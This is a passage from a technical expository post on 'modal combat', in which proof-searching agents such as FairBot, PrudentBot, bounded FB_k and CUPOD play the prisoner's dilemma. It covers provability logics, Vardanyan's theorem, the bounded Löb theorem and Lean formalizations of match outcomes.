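With infinitely many equations, however, a statement can hold at every world without PA proving it. The post therefore treats the family as a single formula with n as a variable. In a simplified version, a more general diagonal lemma gives a formula F(n) for which PA proves ∀n (F(n) ↔ □F(n + 1)). If PA proves ∀n F(n), it also proves each F(n + 1). PA can prove this, so it proves □∀n F(n) → ∀n F(n), and Löb's theorem gives ∀n F(n). A similar argument shows that any two solutions agree.

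Kramár (2015), in *Infinite Modal Combat*, extends this to any family whose members all have the same formula and differ only in which other members they consult. Every member is equivalent to a single ordinary modal agent that has the same formula but consults itself. The members all act alike at world 0, where every box is true, and their actions at each higher world depend only on what happens at lower ones, so they act alike at every world. Löb's theorem turns this argument into a proof in PA. For example, if every ProcrastinationBot searched for proofs in PA, they would all be equivalent to FairBot.

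Kramár counts the original ProcrastinationBot among these families, but its members search for proofs in different theories, which affects what they do. Against DefectBot, Pₙ's action is □ⁿ⁺¹⊥. PrudentBot defects against P₁ because PA+1 cannot prove ¬□□⊥. P₀ passes PrudentBot's test, but it cooperates with PrudentBot only if PA proves that PrudentBot cooperates with P₁. P₀ and PrudentBot therefore defect against each other, although FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate.

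### An agent that depends on the Collatz conjecture

In an ordinary match, the number of boxes limits how long the actions can take to settle. An infinite family may have infinitely many boxes, in which case this limit no longer applies. If each member consults only finitely many others, one can still compute its action at any given world, but there may be no way to tell whether that action will change later.

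Kramár's example is ProveCollatzBot. Kramár intended the first version to cooperate with itself only if it could prove the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. For example, starting from 5 gives 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

The published code does not achieve this. It relies on a second family, CollatzBot. Member number 2 of that family cooperates if PA *fails* to prove that the opponent defects against member number 1. PA cannot prove that one of its own searches fails, so it never proves that this member cooperates. The second ProveCollatzBot therefore always defects, and so does the first, whether or not the conjecture is true.

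A simpler family does depend on the conjecture. Let Cₙ cooperate if PA proves both that n reaches 1 and that the next member cooperates:

Cₙ(Y) ↔ □(n reaches 1) ∧ □Cₙ₊₁(Y).

- If PA proves the Collatz conjecture, Löb's theorem shows that every Cₙ cooperates.
- If the conjecture is false, some number m never reaches 1, so Cₘ defects. PA then cannot prove that Cₘ cooperates, so the member before it defects as well, and so on down to C₁.
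- If the conjecture is true but PA cannot prove it, neither argument applies.

The conjecture is still open, according to ProofAtlas, a website where AI agents work on mathematical problems. The site also lists a candidate for a partial result, which is that a positive fraction of all starting numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 ln(n) steps. It comes from a September 2026 manuscript credited to Lech Mazur. Lean has checked the formal version, but the site has not finished its acceptance review.

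Settling the conjecture would not remove the difficulty. We can replace "n reaches 1" with "program e has not halted after n steps", so that C₁ defects if e halts and cooperates if PA proves that e never halts. Suppose an algorithm could predict C₁ for every program e. One could then write a program that runs this algorithm on its own code, halts if the prediction is "cooperates", and enters an obvious endless loop if the prediction is "defects". If the program halts, C₁ defects. If it loops, PA can prove that it never halts, so C₁ cooperates. The prediction is wrong in both cases, so no such algorithm exists.

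### Why there is no TailBot

Kramár also wanted to build a version of tit-for-tat, the strategy for repeated games that copies the opponent's last move. In a match evaluated world by world, the "last move" is the opponent's action at the previous world. But copying it can prevent a match from settling. Suppose one player copies the other's previous action, while the other does the opposite of the copier's previous action. If both start by cooperating, their actions, with the copier's first, cycle through (C, C), (C, D), (D, D) and (D, C), then repeat.

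A less demanding goal is an agent that eventually settles on cooperation if its opponent does, and not otherwise. Kramár calls this agent TailBot and says it is apparently "the holy grail of modal combat". He argues that it is impossible by introducing EpimenidesBot, which defects exactly when TailBot would cooperate. If two EpimenidesBots played each other and settled on cooperation, TailBot would cooperate in their place, so they would have to defect. If they settled on defection, TailBot would not settle on cooperation, so they could not keep defecting. Their match never settles, so a framework that always gives an outcome cannot contain TailBot.

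One might try to extend the chain beyond all the finite worlds, starting with a world for PA+ω, which contains the axioms of every PA+n. Kramár expects this would only lead to a contest between the players and the prediction algorithm over which could use the longer chain. Barasz and colleagues give a simple example of an agent whose action no PA+n could prove. It cooperates if and only if PA+ω is consistent.

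### EvenBot

Some agents outside the modal class are still easy to predict. EvenBot, also due to Kramár, cooperates if the first world at which its opponent cooperated has an even number. In the version considered here, EvenBot defects until its opponent has cooperated at some lower world. From then on it always cooperates if that world's number was even, and always defects if it was odd. (Kramár warns that his own code is unpolished and may have even and odd the wrong way round.)

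No modal agent behaves like this. Consider opponents that ignore their input, defect below world K and cooperate from world K on. EvenBot cooperates with such an opponent exactly when K is even. If a modal agent with B boxed formulas plays the same opponents, the truth values of those formulas stop changing by world B while the opponent defects. For every K ≥ B, the values are therefore the same when the opponent begins to cooperate, and they evolve identically from then on, so the agent treats all these opponents alike.

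Predicting EvenBot against a modal agent nevertheless takes only polynomial time. EvenBot changes its action at most once in each smaller match, so each match adds at most one world to the number needed before everything settles. Kramár mentions a variant that tests whether the world's number is prime. He leaves open whether a natural class of agents could include EvenBot but exclude families like ProveCollatzBot.

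### Agents that judge whether others are safe

Barasz and colleagues list as an open problem how to study agents that use quantifiers. Their example cooperates with an opponent Y if some formal system proves that Y cooperates with it and that Y is unexploitable, given the consistency of some other system. "Y is unexploitable" means

∀Z (Y(Z) → Z(Y)),

where Z ranges over all agents, so a formula of GL cannot express it. PA cannot express it either if Z may be any arithmetical formula, because by Tarski's theorem PA cannot define truth for all its own sentences. A stronger theory such as set theory can.

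We call this agent the Judge. It searches for proofs in a theory T and assumes a consistency statement κ. If T is standard set theory, the Judge and FairBot cooperate. Set theory proves that all of PA's theorems are true, and hence that FairBot is unexploitable. The rest is the usual circular argument, which works because T proves everything PA does.

The Judge does not cooperate with a copy of itself, however.

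1. Let Z ignore its input and cooperate if and only if κ is false. If κ is true, Z always defects, so T proves that Z is unexploitable given κ.
2. The Judge therefore cooperates with Z exactly when T proves that κ is false.
3. Suppose T proved, given κ, that the Judge is unexploitable. T together with κ would then prove that T does not refute κ, which means that T together with κ is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, T together with κ cannot prove this if it is consistent.

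The Judge can thus certify agents that rely on weaker theories, but not an agent that relies on the Judge's own theory. A different consistency assumption does not help, because the argument works for any κ consistent with T.

### Vardanyan's theorem

These two matches had short solutions, but no general method can replace GL for agents with quantifiers. The natural candidate is quantified provability logic, whose formulas can contain □, the quantifiers ∀ and ∃, and predicate letters such as A(x). A formula belongs to the logic if PA proves every sentence obtained by replacing the predicate letters with arithmetical formulas.

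One member is □∀x A(x) → ∀x □A(x), which means that if PA proves a general claim, it proves every instance. The converse, ∀x □A(x) → □∀x A(x), is not a member. Let A(x) mean "x does not encode a PA proof of 0 = 1". PA proves ∀x □A(x), since it can check any particular number, and if some number did encode such a proof, PA would prove everything. But □∀x A(x) would mean that PA proves its own consistency. Similarly, PA might prove an agent safe against each opponent in some class without proving it safe against the whole class.

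*An Escape from Vardanyan's Theorem* (de Almeida Borges and Joosten, 2023) describes the history of the problem. Logicians first hoped to get the whole logic by combining GL with the ordinary rules for quantifiers. Franco Montagna then found a valid principle that this combination does not prove. Later, Valery Vardanyan and Vann McGee independently proved that the logic is Π⁰₂-complete.

A Π⁰₂ question has the form "for every x, is there a y such that …?", where a program can check the condition. Membership in quantified provability logic has this form: for every way of replacing the predicate letters, is there a PA proof? The corresponding question for formulas without quantifiers has the same form, but Solovay's theorem reduces it to the decidable logic GL. With quantifiers, no such reduction exists, because Vardanyan's theorem shows that the problem is as hard as any Π⁰₂ question. This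 makes it exactly as hard as deciding whether a program halts on every input.

This is worse than the undecidability of PA, because a program can still list PA's theorems by going through all proofs. For quantified provability logic, no program can list just the valid formulas, or just the invalid ones. So no computer-checkable system of axioms and rules has exactly the valid formulas as its theorems.

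Most attempts to simplify the problem fail. Vardanyan showed that it remains Π⁰₂-complete with a single one-place predicate letter and no box inside another. Alessandro Berarducci showed that it is just as hard if only Σ₁ formulas, which assert that a number with some checkable property exists, may replace the predicate letters. *No Escape from Vardanyan's Theorem*, by Albert Visser and Maartje de Jonge, extended the theorem from PA to most other theories.

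Adding quantifiers makes the problem even harder for GLS, which describes what is true and not just what PA proves. Sergei Artemov showed that no arithmetical formula can define the set of always-true quantified formulas, because predicate letters and □ together can describe the whole numbers completely. One formula can require some predicates to obey the basic laws of addition and multiplication, and require PA to prove every true instance of these predicates and refute every false one. The predicates are then computable, and by a theorem of Stanley Tennenbaum, only the ordinary whole numbers have computable addition and multiplication satisfying those laws. An algorithm for always-true formulas would therefore decide every question of arithmetic.

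Individual matches also become unpredictable if an agent's formula may contain any arithmetical sentence. For example, predicting an agent that ignores its input and cooperates if PA proves a sentence S requires deciding whether PA proves S, which no algorithm can do for every S.

### A decidable fragment

De Almeida Borges and Joosten avoid Vardanyan's theorem by restricting the language. Their logic, QRC₁, has ⊤, predicate letters, "and", ∀ and ◇, which stands for consistency. It has no negation, "or", implication or □. Its statements have the form "B follows from A", where A and B are formulas of this kind. For example, ◇A follows from ◇◇A, and ∀x ◇A(x) follows from ◇∀x A(x).

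*Quantified Reflection Calculus with one modality* (2020) introduced the logic QRC₁, proved that its theorems hold in arithmetic, and conjectured the converse. *An Escape from Vardanyan's Theorem* proved this conjecture using a construction similar to Solovay's. Every statement that is not a theorem of QRC₁ has a finite countermodel, so an algorithm that searches for a proof and a countermodel at the same time will always find one of them.

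The restriction excludes the Judge, because "Y is unexploitable" contains an implication. Artemov and Giorgi Japaridze had earlier shown that a fragment allowing implication but only one variable is also decidable. Unexploitability relates two agents, Y and Z, so it does not fit easily into that fragment either. No algorithm therefore solves the 2014 problem in general, though a more restricted class of quantifying agents might still be predictable.

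### FairBots that use different theories

Players can also differ in what they accept as a proof. Barasz and colleagues point out that two FairBots can cooperate even if their theories contradict each other. It is enough that both theories contain a common theory to which Löb's theorem applies, and that the common theory can prove this. One FairBot might search in PA+1 and the other in PA with the axiom □⊥, which states that PA is inconsistent:

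p ↔ □(¬□⊥ → q) and q ↔ □(□⊥ → p).

Both cooperate at world 0 and therefore at every later world.

The second FairBot can be exploited, however, because its theory proves falsehoods. An opponent that cooperates if and only if □⊥ is true will defect, but PA with the axiom □⊥ proves that it cooperates. Agents' theories need only share some principles of proof for the agents to cooperate, but an agent is unexploitable only if the relevant theorems of its theory are true.

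Both conditions can be written as formulas of GL, as can all searches in PA+n, so the usual world-by-world procedure predicts these matches. This no longer holds if an agent uses a prover stronger than every theory PA+n.

### Provers with stronger oracles

Suppose an agent may use, besides the axioms of PA, any true sentence of the form "every number has property P", where a program can check whether a given number has P. Logicians call sentences of this form Π₁ sentences. Examples are "this program never halts" and "PA is consistent". We write □₁A if A follows in PA from some true Π₁ sentence. □₂ allows true Π₂ sentences, and so on, while □₀ is the ordinary box. The subscript indicates the kind of prover, not the number of boxes in a row. As before, ◇ₙA is short for ¬□ₙ¬A.

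The logic of all these boxes is GLP, which Japaridze introduced in 1986. Beklemishev, Fernández-Duque and Joosten (2018), in *On provability logics with linearly ordered modalities*, give its principles:

- Each □ₙ obeys the laws of GL.
- □ₘA → □ₙA if m ≤ n, because a stronger prover proves everything a weaker one does.
- ◇ₘA → □ₙ◇ₘA if m < n, because a stronger prover can prove that a weaker one fails to refute A.

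With the last principle, PrudentBot can cooperate with the □ᵏq agent for every k, which no single PA+n allows. Let it use □₁ to test how its opponent treats DefectBot:

X(Y) ↔ □₀Y(X) ∧ □₁¬Y(DB).

Against DefectBot, the □ᵏq agent's action is □ᵏ⊥. GLP proves □₁¬□ᵏ⊥ for every k, so all these agents pass the test. The match equation then reduces to p ↔ □ᵏ⁺¹p, so by Löb's theorem both players cooperate. The new agent still defects against CooperateBot, because PA cannot prove a falsehood even with true Π₁ sentences as added axioms.

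Matches between agents with such provers always have a computable outcome. Beklemishev and his co-authors note that GLP is decidable and that its equations have unique solutions if the unknown occurs only inside boxes of any kind. The same holds for systems of equations. Every letterless formula is equivalent to a Boolean combination of statements of the form ◇ₐ◇ᵦ…⊤. These statements are all true if PA proves only truths, so one can evaluate the formula by replacing each of them with ⊤, as in Boolos's solution of Friedman's problem.

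The same paper allows the boxes to form any linear order, even an infinite one that continues beyond □₀, □₁, □₂ and so on. The logic remains decidable if a program can compute the order. Each formula contains only finitely many kinds of box, and only their relative strength matters. A match that uses □₅ and □₁₀₀₀ is therefore no harder to predict than one that uses □₀ and □₁.

### The cost of many boxes

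Deciding letterless formulas of GL takes polynomial time. Pakhomov proved that deciding letterless formulas of GLP is PSPACE-complete when the number of different boxes is unlimited, but takes polynomial time for any fixed number.

The first result uses true-or-false formulas with quantifiers, such as "there is a value of x₀ such that for every value of x₁ …". Deciding whether such a formula is true is the standard PSPACE-complete problem. Pakhomov translates these formulas into GLP formulas with no propositional letters. With two variables, x₀ becomes ◇₁◇₆⊤ and x₁ becomes ◇₃◇₄⊤. "There is a value of x₀ such that A" becomes ◇₀◇₇◇₀A, and "there is a value of x₁ such that A" becomes ◇₂◇₅◇₂A. "For every" becomes "there is no … such that not", with an extra condition that keeps the formula within the intended worlds.

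This works because a diamond with a higher number cannot affect a statement that begins with a lower-numbered one. For example, ◇₂(A ∧ ◇₁B) is equivalent to ◇₂A ∧ ◇₁B. Choosing a value for x₁ with ◇₂◇₅◇₂ therefore does not change ◇₁◇₆⊤, the value of x₀. But these diamonds can lead to worlds where ◇₃◇₄⊤ is true and to others where it is false, so both values of x₁ are available. A formula with n variables requires 4n kinds of box.

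This makes some very simple agents hard to predict. For each letterless formula A of GLP, there is an agent that ignores its opponent and cooperates if PA proves A. Predicting its action means deciding whether GLP proves A, which is PSPACE-hard if A may contain any number of different boxes.

For a fixed number of boxes, Pakhomov uses a model devised by Konstantin Ignatiev, in which the worlds are sequences of ordinals. Ordinals continue the whole numbers with ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then ω·2, and later ω², ω³ and beyond. With one box, the worlds are the whole numbers, which gives the familiar chain. With two boxes, each world is a pair (α, β), where β can be at most the exponent of the last term of α. If α = ω² + ω, for example, the last term is ω¹, so β can be 0 or 1. □₀A is true at a world if A is true at all worlds with a smaller α, and □₁A is true if A is true at all worlds with the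 same α and a smaller β.

As with GL, the algorithm computes a finite description of the set of worlds where each part of the formula holds. It divides the possible values of α into intervals and, for each interval, stores a description of the allowed values of β. With more boxes, that description contains further intervals, and so on. The number of intervals at each level is at most the length of the formula. GLP proves the formula if it holds in every world.

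For a formula of length s with n kinds of box, this takes time at most proportional to sⁿ⁺³, which Pakhomov says can be improved to sⁿ⁺². The bound applies once the unknowns have been eliminated, but the solution of a match equation may be much longer than the equation. The theorem therefore does not show that every match with n kinds of box can be predicted in polynomial time.

Even for letterless formulas, the exponent makes the method impractical when n is large. With 40 kinds of box, enough to encode ten variables, the better bound is s⁴². Pakhomov conjectures that no fixed exponent suffices for every n. Proving this would be very hard, because a proof would also show that PTIME and PSPACE are different.

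## Agents with a limit on proof length

GL ignores the length of proofs, but a real program can search only up to some limit k. The bounded version of FairBot, FB_k, goes through every string of at most k symbols and checks whether any of them is a PA proof that the opponent cooperates with FB_k. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. Write □ₖA for "A has a PA proof of at most k symbols". Then for every opponent Y,

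FB_k(Y) ↔ □ₖY(FB_k).

The subscript now limits the length of a proof, whereas in GLP it indicated the kind of prover. Length is measured in symbols rather than lines because a single line can be any length.

Like FairBot, FB_k is unexploitable if PA proves only truths. But FB_k always halts, so PA can prove whatever it does, and showing that one of its searches fails doesn't require PA+1. The length of the proof matters instead, because FB_k can't use a proof longer than k symbols.

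### The cost of searching

Critch and colleagues write the search as a short Python program that tries all strings in alphabetical order. Its alphabet has 100 characters, so there are 100ᵏ strings of length k. A computer that had checked 10¹⁸ strings per second since the Big Bang would not yet have finished the strings of 18 characters. Eighteen characters are too few to write down the statement FB_k has to prove, let alone a proof of it.

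Nobody knows whether this exponential growth is avoidable. Deciding whether a sentence A has a proof of at most k symbols is an NP problem if k is written in unary, as a row of k strokes. The proof is the certificate, and checking it takes polynomial time because the input is at least as long as the proof. In decimal notation, a limit of 10¹² takes only 13 digits, but the proof may have 10¹² symbols, so reading the proof could take exponentially longer than reading the question.

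The problem is also as hard as any other in NP. For any propositional formula, let A be the sentence "some assignment of truth values makes this formula true". If the formula is satisfiable, A has a short proof, consisting of such an assignment and a check that it works. If not, A is false and has no proof. A fast test for short proofs would therefore give a fast test for satisfiability, so bounded proof search is NP-complete.

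When FB_k cooperates, a proof of at most k symbols certifies that it does. Confirming that it defects means confirming that every candidate proof within that limit fails, and there may be no comparably short way to do this.

### Löb's theorem for short proofs

Two copies of FB_k can cooperate with each other, but most people expect them to defect, since each cooperates only after finding a proof that the other does. The blog post *osgt is weird* gives the argument for defection, that FB_k cannot write down a complete simulation of FB_k writing down a complete simulation of FB_k, and so on, in a finite number of symbols.

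The argument is wrong. Critch proved in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016; journal version 2019) that the two copies cooperate if k is large enough. He had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the copies would do, and all of them either gave the wrong answer at first or gave an invalid argument for the right one, such as that cooperating would be better for both. Critch and colleagues later asked about 100 graduate students and faculty in computer science the same question. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% expected the search to end without finding a proof and the program to defect.

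The theorem behind the result requires a version of PA that can write the number k in roughly log k symbols, as binary notation does, and that lets proofs introduce abbreviations for long expressions. If A has a proof of ℓ symbols, PA can prove that such a proof exists by checking it step by step. The theorem also needs an upper bound, E(ℓ), on the length of this second proof.

**Parametric bounded Löb theorem.** Let p(k) be a formula about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows faster than E(c log k) for every constant c. Suppose PA proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k) is true. Then there is a threshold k̂ such that PA proves that p(k) is true for every k > k̂.

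For two copies of FB_k, let p(k) say that FB_k cooperates with itself, and let f(k) = k. The supposition holds by the definition of FB_k. Critch argues that in a well-designed proof system E(ℓ) should be roughly proportional to ℓ, and in that case f only has to grow faster than every multiple of log k. (The restatement by Critch and his later co-authors asks only that f exceed *some* multiple of log k, which is less than the proof uses. Their own applications meet the stronger condition.)

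The proof follows the proof of Löb's theorem but keeps track of lengths. Here it is for FB_k, assuming that E(ℓ) is at most eℓ for some constant e. Let m be the square root of k, rounded down.

1. A version of the diagonal lemma supplies a formula ψ(k) such that PA proves, for every k, ψ(k) ↔ (□ₘψ(k) → p(k)).
2. That general proof has a fixed length. Applying it to a particular k means writing down the number k, which adds only a multiple of log k symbols. So if ψ(k) has a proof of at most m symbols, then □ₘψ(k) → p(k) has one that is only slightly longer.
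3. If ψ(k) has a proof of at most m symbols, then PA can prove that it does, in at most em symbols.
4. Combining the proofs from steps 2 and 3 gives a proof of p(k). Its length is at most m + em plus a multiple of log k, which is less than k once k is large, because m is only √k.
5. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so for all large k it proves □ₘψ(k) → □ₖp(k). By the definition of FB_k it also proves □ₖp(k) → p(k). Together these give □ₘψ(k) → p(k), which is equivalent to ψ(k).
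6. PA has now proved ψ(k) for all large k in a single proof of fixed length. Applying this proof to a particular k again costs only a multiple of log k symbols, which is less than m for large k. So □ₘψ(k) is true, and by step 5 so is p(k).

This proof avoids the infinite regress because no step in it simulates a search. The limit k appears in the proof only as a written number. Raising k from 10⁶ to 10¹² nearly doubles the number of digits in k but allows a million times as many symbols in the proof.

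Anyone who follows the argument can predict, without running either agent, that two copies of FB_k cooperate for every k above the threshold. Running one by brute force could require checking 100ᵏ strings.

Critch assumed the bound on E for the proof system. Duclaux and colleagues proved it for one concrete system, PA with two extra symbols for the actions. They showed that E(ℓ) is at most a polynomial of degree 16, which is enough because the argument applies E only to proofs whose length is a power of log k. The proof of this bound takes up 96,000 of the roughly 159,000 lines of their formalization in the proof checker Lean, most of which AI agents wrote.

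### Long opponents and unequal limits

A proof that an opponent cooperates has to mention that opponent. Duclaux and her co-authors use a measure of length under which a proof is never shorter than the sentence it proves. For any k, adding enough random comments to CooperateBot therefore makes the statement that it cooperates too long for FB_k's proof limit, so FB_k defects.

The same thing can happen between two bounded FairBots with different limits. Suppose FB_m plays FB_n, where n is a number with more than m binary digits and no shorter description. A proof of at most m symbols is too short to mention FB_n, so FB_m defects. FB_n then defects too, because the statement that FB_m cooperates is false and has no proof. So there is no threshold r such that FB_m and FB_n cooperate for *all* m and n above r.

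Agents whose limits differ more moderately can still cooperate. For FB_k against FB_2k, let p(k) be the statement that both cooperate, and let f(k) be k/2. A proof of p(k) needs only a few more symbols to become a proof that either program cooperates, and 2k has only one more binary digit than k. The theorem therefore applies, and the two programs cooperate if k is large enough.

Critch deals with long opponents by letting the limit grow with the length of the opponent's code. For an increasing function G, he calls an agent A_k **G-fair** if PA proves that A_k cooperates whenever "the opponent cooperates with A_k" has a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) symbols, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's code. He proves that if G grows fast enough, any two G-fair agents A and B, however different otherwise, have a threshold r such that A_m and B_n cooperate with each other for all m and n above r.

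"Fast enough" means that G(ℓ) > 6f(2^ℓ) for some function f that grows faster than E(c log k) for every constant c but slower than k. The power of two appears because a program with the limit k must contain k in its code, so ℓ is greater than log k. If E(ℓ) is proportional to ℓ, we can use f(k) = (log k)², and G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² is enough. Against an opponent whose code has 1,000 symbols, this adds seven million symbols to the limit.

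A G-fair agent can fail to recognise a cooperator because, as Critch and colleagues point out, the opponent's cooperation must be "legible", that is, easy enough to prove. The agent may therefore defect against an opponent that cooperates but has tangled code. Critch and colleagues like this feature because it rewards programs that others can understand. They ask under what conditions a population containing some agents that reward legible cooperation would evolve to contain only such agents.

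### How large the threshold is

Nobody has published a value of k̂. It depends on the length of the fixed proof in step 6, the function E and the length added by combining proofs, so it varies with the details of the proof system. Duclaux and colleagues prove some of the lemmas with Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees that a proof exists but doesn't indicate its length. They therefore show that their thresholds exist but don't compute them.

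If one ignores the constants in their polynomial bound and keeps only the sixteenth power, the argument works only if k is greater than (log₂ k)¹⁶. This fails for every k from 3 to about 3 × 10³². The true threshold may be far lower, because the argument gives only an upper bound on proof length, and the shortest proofs may be shorter.

When k is too small for any relevant proof, FB_k defects against everyone, including CooperateBot. For larger k, up to k̂, the theorem does not determine what FB_k does. It does not rule out that FB_k cooperates with itself at one limit and defects at a slightly higher one, because each k defines a different program with a different sentence to prove.

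Critch and colleagues list two open problems about limits on proof length. The first is to develop a bounded version of GL that tracks how long a proof each box requires. The second is to improve the Haskell program for modal agents so that it reports the limits at which each search succeeds, along with the outcome of a match.

### Agents that most people misjudge

Critch and his co-authors call FB_k "DUPOC", for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and compare it with three other agents. Each searches for proofs of at most k symbols.

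- CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") defects if it proves that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates.
- CIMCIC cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, then my opponent cooperates", and otherwise defects.
- DIMCID defects if it proves "if I cooperate, then my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates.

CUPOD looks like the most generous of the four because it defects only after proving that its opponent does, so it never exploits anyone. Two CUPODs still defect against each other if k is large, because the bounded Löb theorem applies to "CUPOD defects against itself" in the same way as to "FB_k cooperates with itself". If k is small, they cooperate. CUPOD with k = 10 cooperates even with DefectBot, because ten characters are too few to prove that DefectBot defects.

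Critch and his co-authors suggest that something similar could happen to human institutions. Two organisations may get along only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. Greater openness could then make the expectation of defection self-fulfilling. They advise such organisations to adopt policies more like DUPOC's before becoming more open.

Agents that randomise can also cooperate with each other. In a randomised version of FB_k, the agent cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If k is large and q is at least 0.5, two such agents both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1. For q = 0.9, this lower bound is 0.8, and the probability is 0.81 if their random choices are independent.

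The table gives the outcomes for large k when both agents have the same limit.

| Match | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|
| FB_k, FB_k | C, C | Critch |
| CUPOD, CUPOD | D, D | Critch and colleagues |
| CIMCIC, CIMCIC | C, C | Critch and colleagues |
| FB_k, CIMCIC | C, C | Critch and colleagues |
| DIMCID, DIMCID | D, D | Critch and colleagues |
| CUPOD, DIMCID | D, D | Critch and colleagues |
| DIMCID, CooperateBot | D, C | Duclaux and colleagues |
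| FB_k, CUPOD | D, C | Duclaux and colleagues |
| FB_k, DIMCID | D, D | Duclaux and colleagues |
| CUPOD, CIMCIC | C, C or C, D or D, D | Open |

Duclaux and her co-authors prove that DIMCID defects against every opponent once k is large enough. Its inventors had made a mistake about this in an exercise marked "easy", which asks what DIMCID does against CooperateBot. Their answer is that both cooperate. The version without a limit shows why DIMCID defects. Let d mean that DIMCID defects and e that its opponent defects. "If I cooperate, then my opponent defects" is equivalent to d ∨ e, so DIMCID's equation is d ↔ □(d ∨ e). Sambin's method solves this in one step and gives □(⊤ ∨ e), which simplifies to ⊤. If DIMCID finds a proof of the quoted statement, it defects, and that makes the statement true whatever the opponent does. The result also settles the match between FB_k and DIMCID, which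 Critch and his co-authors had left open. FB_k cannot prove that DIMCID cooperates, since that is false, so both defect.

CIMCIC is better designed. It cooperates when it finds its proof, which makes the condition "if I cooperate" true, so the proof gives it information about its opponent. Without a limit on proof length, it is one of the reworded versions of FairBot, p ↔ □(p → q).

The match between FB_k and CUPOD was open until 2026, although Critch and his co-authors had conjectured the right answer. If the two programs were exact mirror images, with C and D exchanged, they would have to take opposite actions, and FB_k would be the one to defect because it is unexploitable. They look like mirror images, but the proof checker inside each program treats C and D as different symbols, so exchanging them might make a short proof longer.

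Duclaux and her co-authors removed this obstacle by choosing a proof system with one symbol for each action and an axiom that one of them stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Exchanging the two symbols throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The proof searches by FB_k and CUPOD therefore either both succeed or both fail, and the only possible outcome is that FB_k defects and CUPOD cooperates. This holds for every k. The result covers only this proof system, but GL gives the same prediction for the two agents without proof-length limits.

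### Proving that a search failed

The match between CUPOD and CIMCIC is harder, because the outcome depends on whether one agent can prove, within its own limit, that the other's search fails. Such a proof can be too long even when the search does fail. For example, a program might search for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against itself, cooperate if it finds one, and defect otherwise. Finding one would make the proved statement false, so if PA proves only truths, the search fails and the program defects. The statement that it defects against itself is then true but has no proof of at most k symbols. PA can still prove it by checking every candidate proof, but that takes more than k symbols.

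How much longer such proofs must be in general is a question about consistency. For any particular n, PA can prove that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. Duclaux and colleagues cite results by Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showing that this proof needs at least n^ε symbols for some ε greater than 0. As far as they know, it is an open question whether about n symbols are enough in their system. A successful search in the unresolved matches would show that they are.

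Every outcome that remains undecided among the 12 programs they study depends on this question. They settle 69 of the 78 pairings, counting each program against itself. For the other nine, they prove what the outcome is if the proof of failure fits within k and what it is if it does not. For CUPOD against CIMCIC, each of the three outcomes in the table corresponds to a different set of successful searches. If neither agent finds its proof, CUPOD cooperates and CIMCIC defects, as GL predicts for the versions without limits.

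Even an agent that cooperates with almost everyone can cause this difficulty. CupodTrollBot defects if its search finds a proof that its opponent's code is identical to CUPOD's, and otherwise cooperates. It always cooperates with FB_k. But to prove this, FB_k has to prove that CupodTrollBot's search fails, and nobody knows whether k symbols are enough for that proof.

### Do the results about unlimited agents carry over?

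Barasz and colleagues justified working with unlimited agents by saying that bounded versions of all their tools exist, and that "with the right parameters all of our theorems will hold" for bounded agents. They did not prove this, but the bounded Löb theorem has since confirmed it for FairBot's cooperation with itself.

PrudentBot is harder to adapt to a proof-length limit because, to check how FairBot treats DefectBot, it has to prove that a search fails. The original version uses PA+1 for this. Critch and his co-authors listed whether a bounded PrudentBot exists as an open problem, and Duclaux and colleagues built one that uses the same limit k for both of its searches. It defects against CooperateBot, as it should. Whether it cooperates with FB_k or with a copy of itself depends on the open question about consistency. If the necessary proofs don't fit within k, it defects in both matches,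 the two in which a prudent agent most needs to cooperate.

Duclaux and her co-authors remark that a bounded agent can't use a stronger theory, only a larger limit on proof length. A larger limit solves the problem if PrudentBot uses a limit of k for the proof that its opponent cooperates, and a much larger limit K for the proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot.

1. Against DefectBot, a copy of this PrudentBot defects because its first search fails. One can prove this by listing all strings of at most k symbols and showing that none is a proof that DefectBot cooperates. Choose K large enough for this list, which has about 100ᵏ entries.
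2. PA can prove for all k at once that PrudentBot's second search succeeds against its copy. If the copy's first search fails, the list is the required proof. If it succeeds, PA is inconsistent and proves everything, including the required statement, in only slightly more than k symbols.
3. What remains is the first search, in which each copy looks for a proof that the other cooperates. This has the circular form covered by the bounded Löb theorem, so both copies cooperate if k is large enough.

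The same reasoning works for PrudentBot against FB_k, so suitable parameters exist. But K grows exponentially with k, and a brute-force search up to K takes about 100ᴷ steps. If there are much shorter proofs that a search fails, a smaller K would be enough.

Other results carry over only in a weaker form. FairBot and CIMCIC are the same agent in GL, but they might behave differently against CUPOD once their searches have a limit, because FB_k certainly defects and CIMCIC may not. Results about all opponents also have to change, because the limit an agent needs depends on its opponent, and for every k there is a cooperator too long for FB_k to recognise. Critch expected that perhaps every theorem of GL would have a bounded counterpart, but in 2022 he and his co-authors still considered it unclear whether existing results were sufficient for all modal agents. The 2014 claim is best read as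 a well-supported conjecture about each match separately, with limits chosen for that match.

Barasz and colleagues warned of the "intractably long computations that might perhaps be necessary" even for bounded agents. This is consistent with their other claim, which is that suitable limits exist, not that programs using them need little computation. An outside observer can still predict the outcome by proving it, without running the agents' search.

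The order in which the agents try candidate proofs also affects their running time, though not the theorem. Critch and colleagues note that if both copies of FB_k tried the proof of their own cooperation first, the copies would finish in a fraction of a second. They conjecture that two such programs, using a heuristic search in an existing proof assistant, could cooperate on an ordinary computer. It is less clear how far the two implementations could differ before the search became too slow.

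Automated provers can already find many of these proofs from outside the match. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* describes a Lean library of nine programs with bounded proof search and 45 theorems that give the outcomes of their matches. People wrote the original proofs, and an AI system then proved 40 of the theorems on its own.

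## From one match to a population

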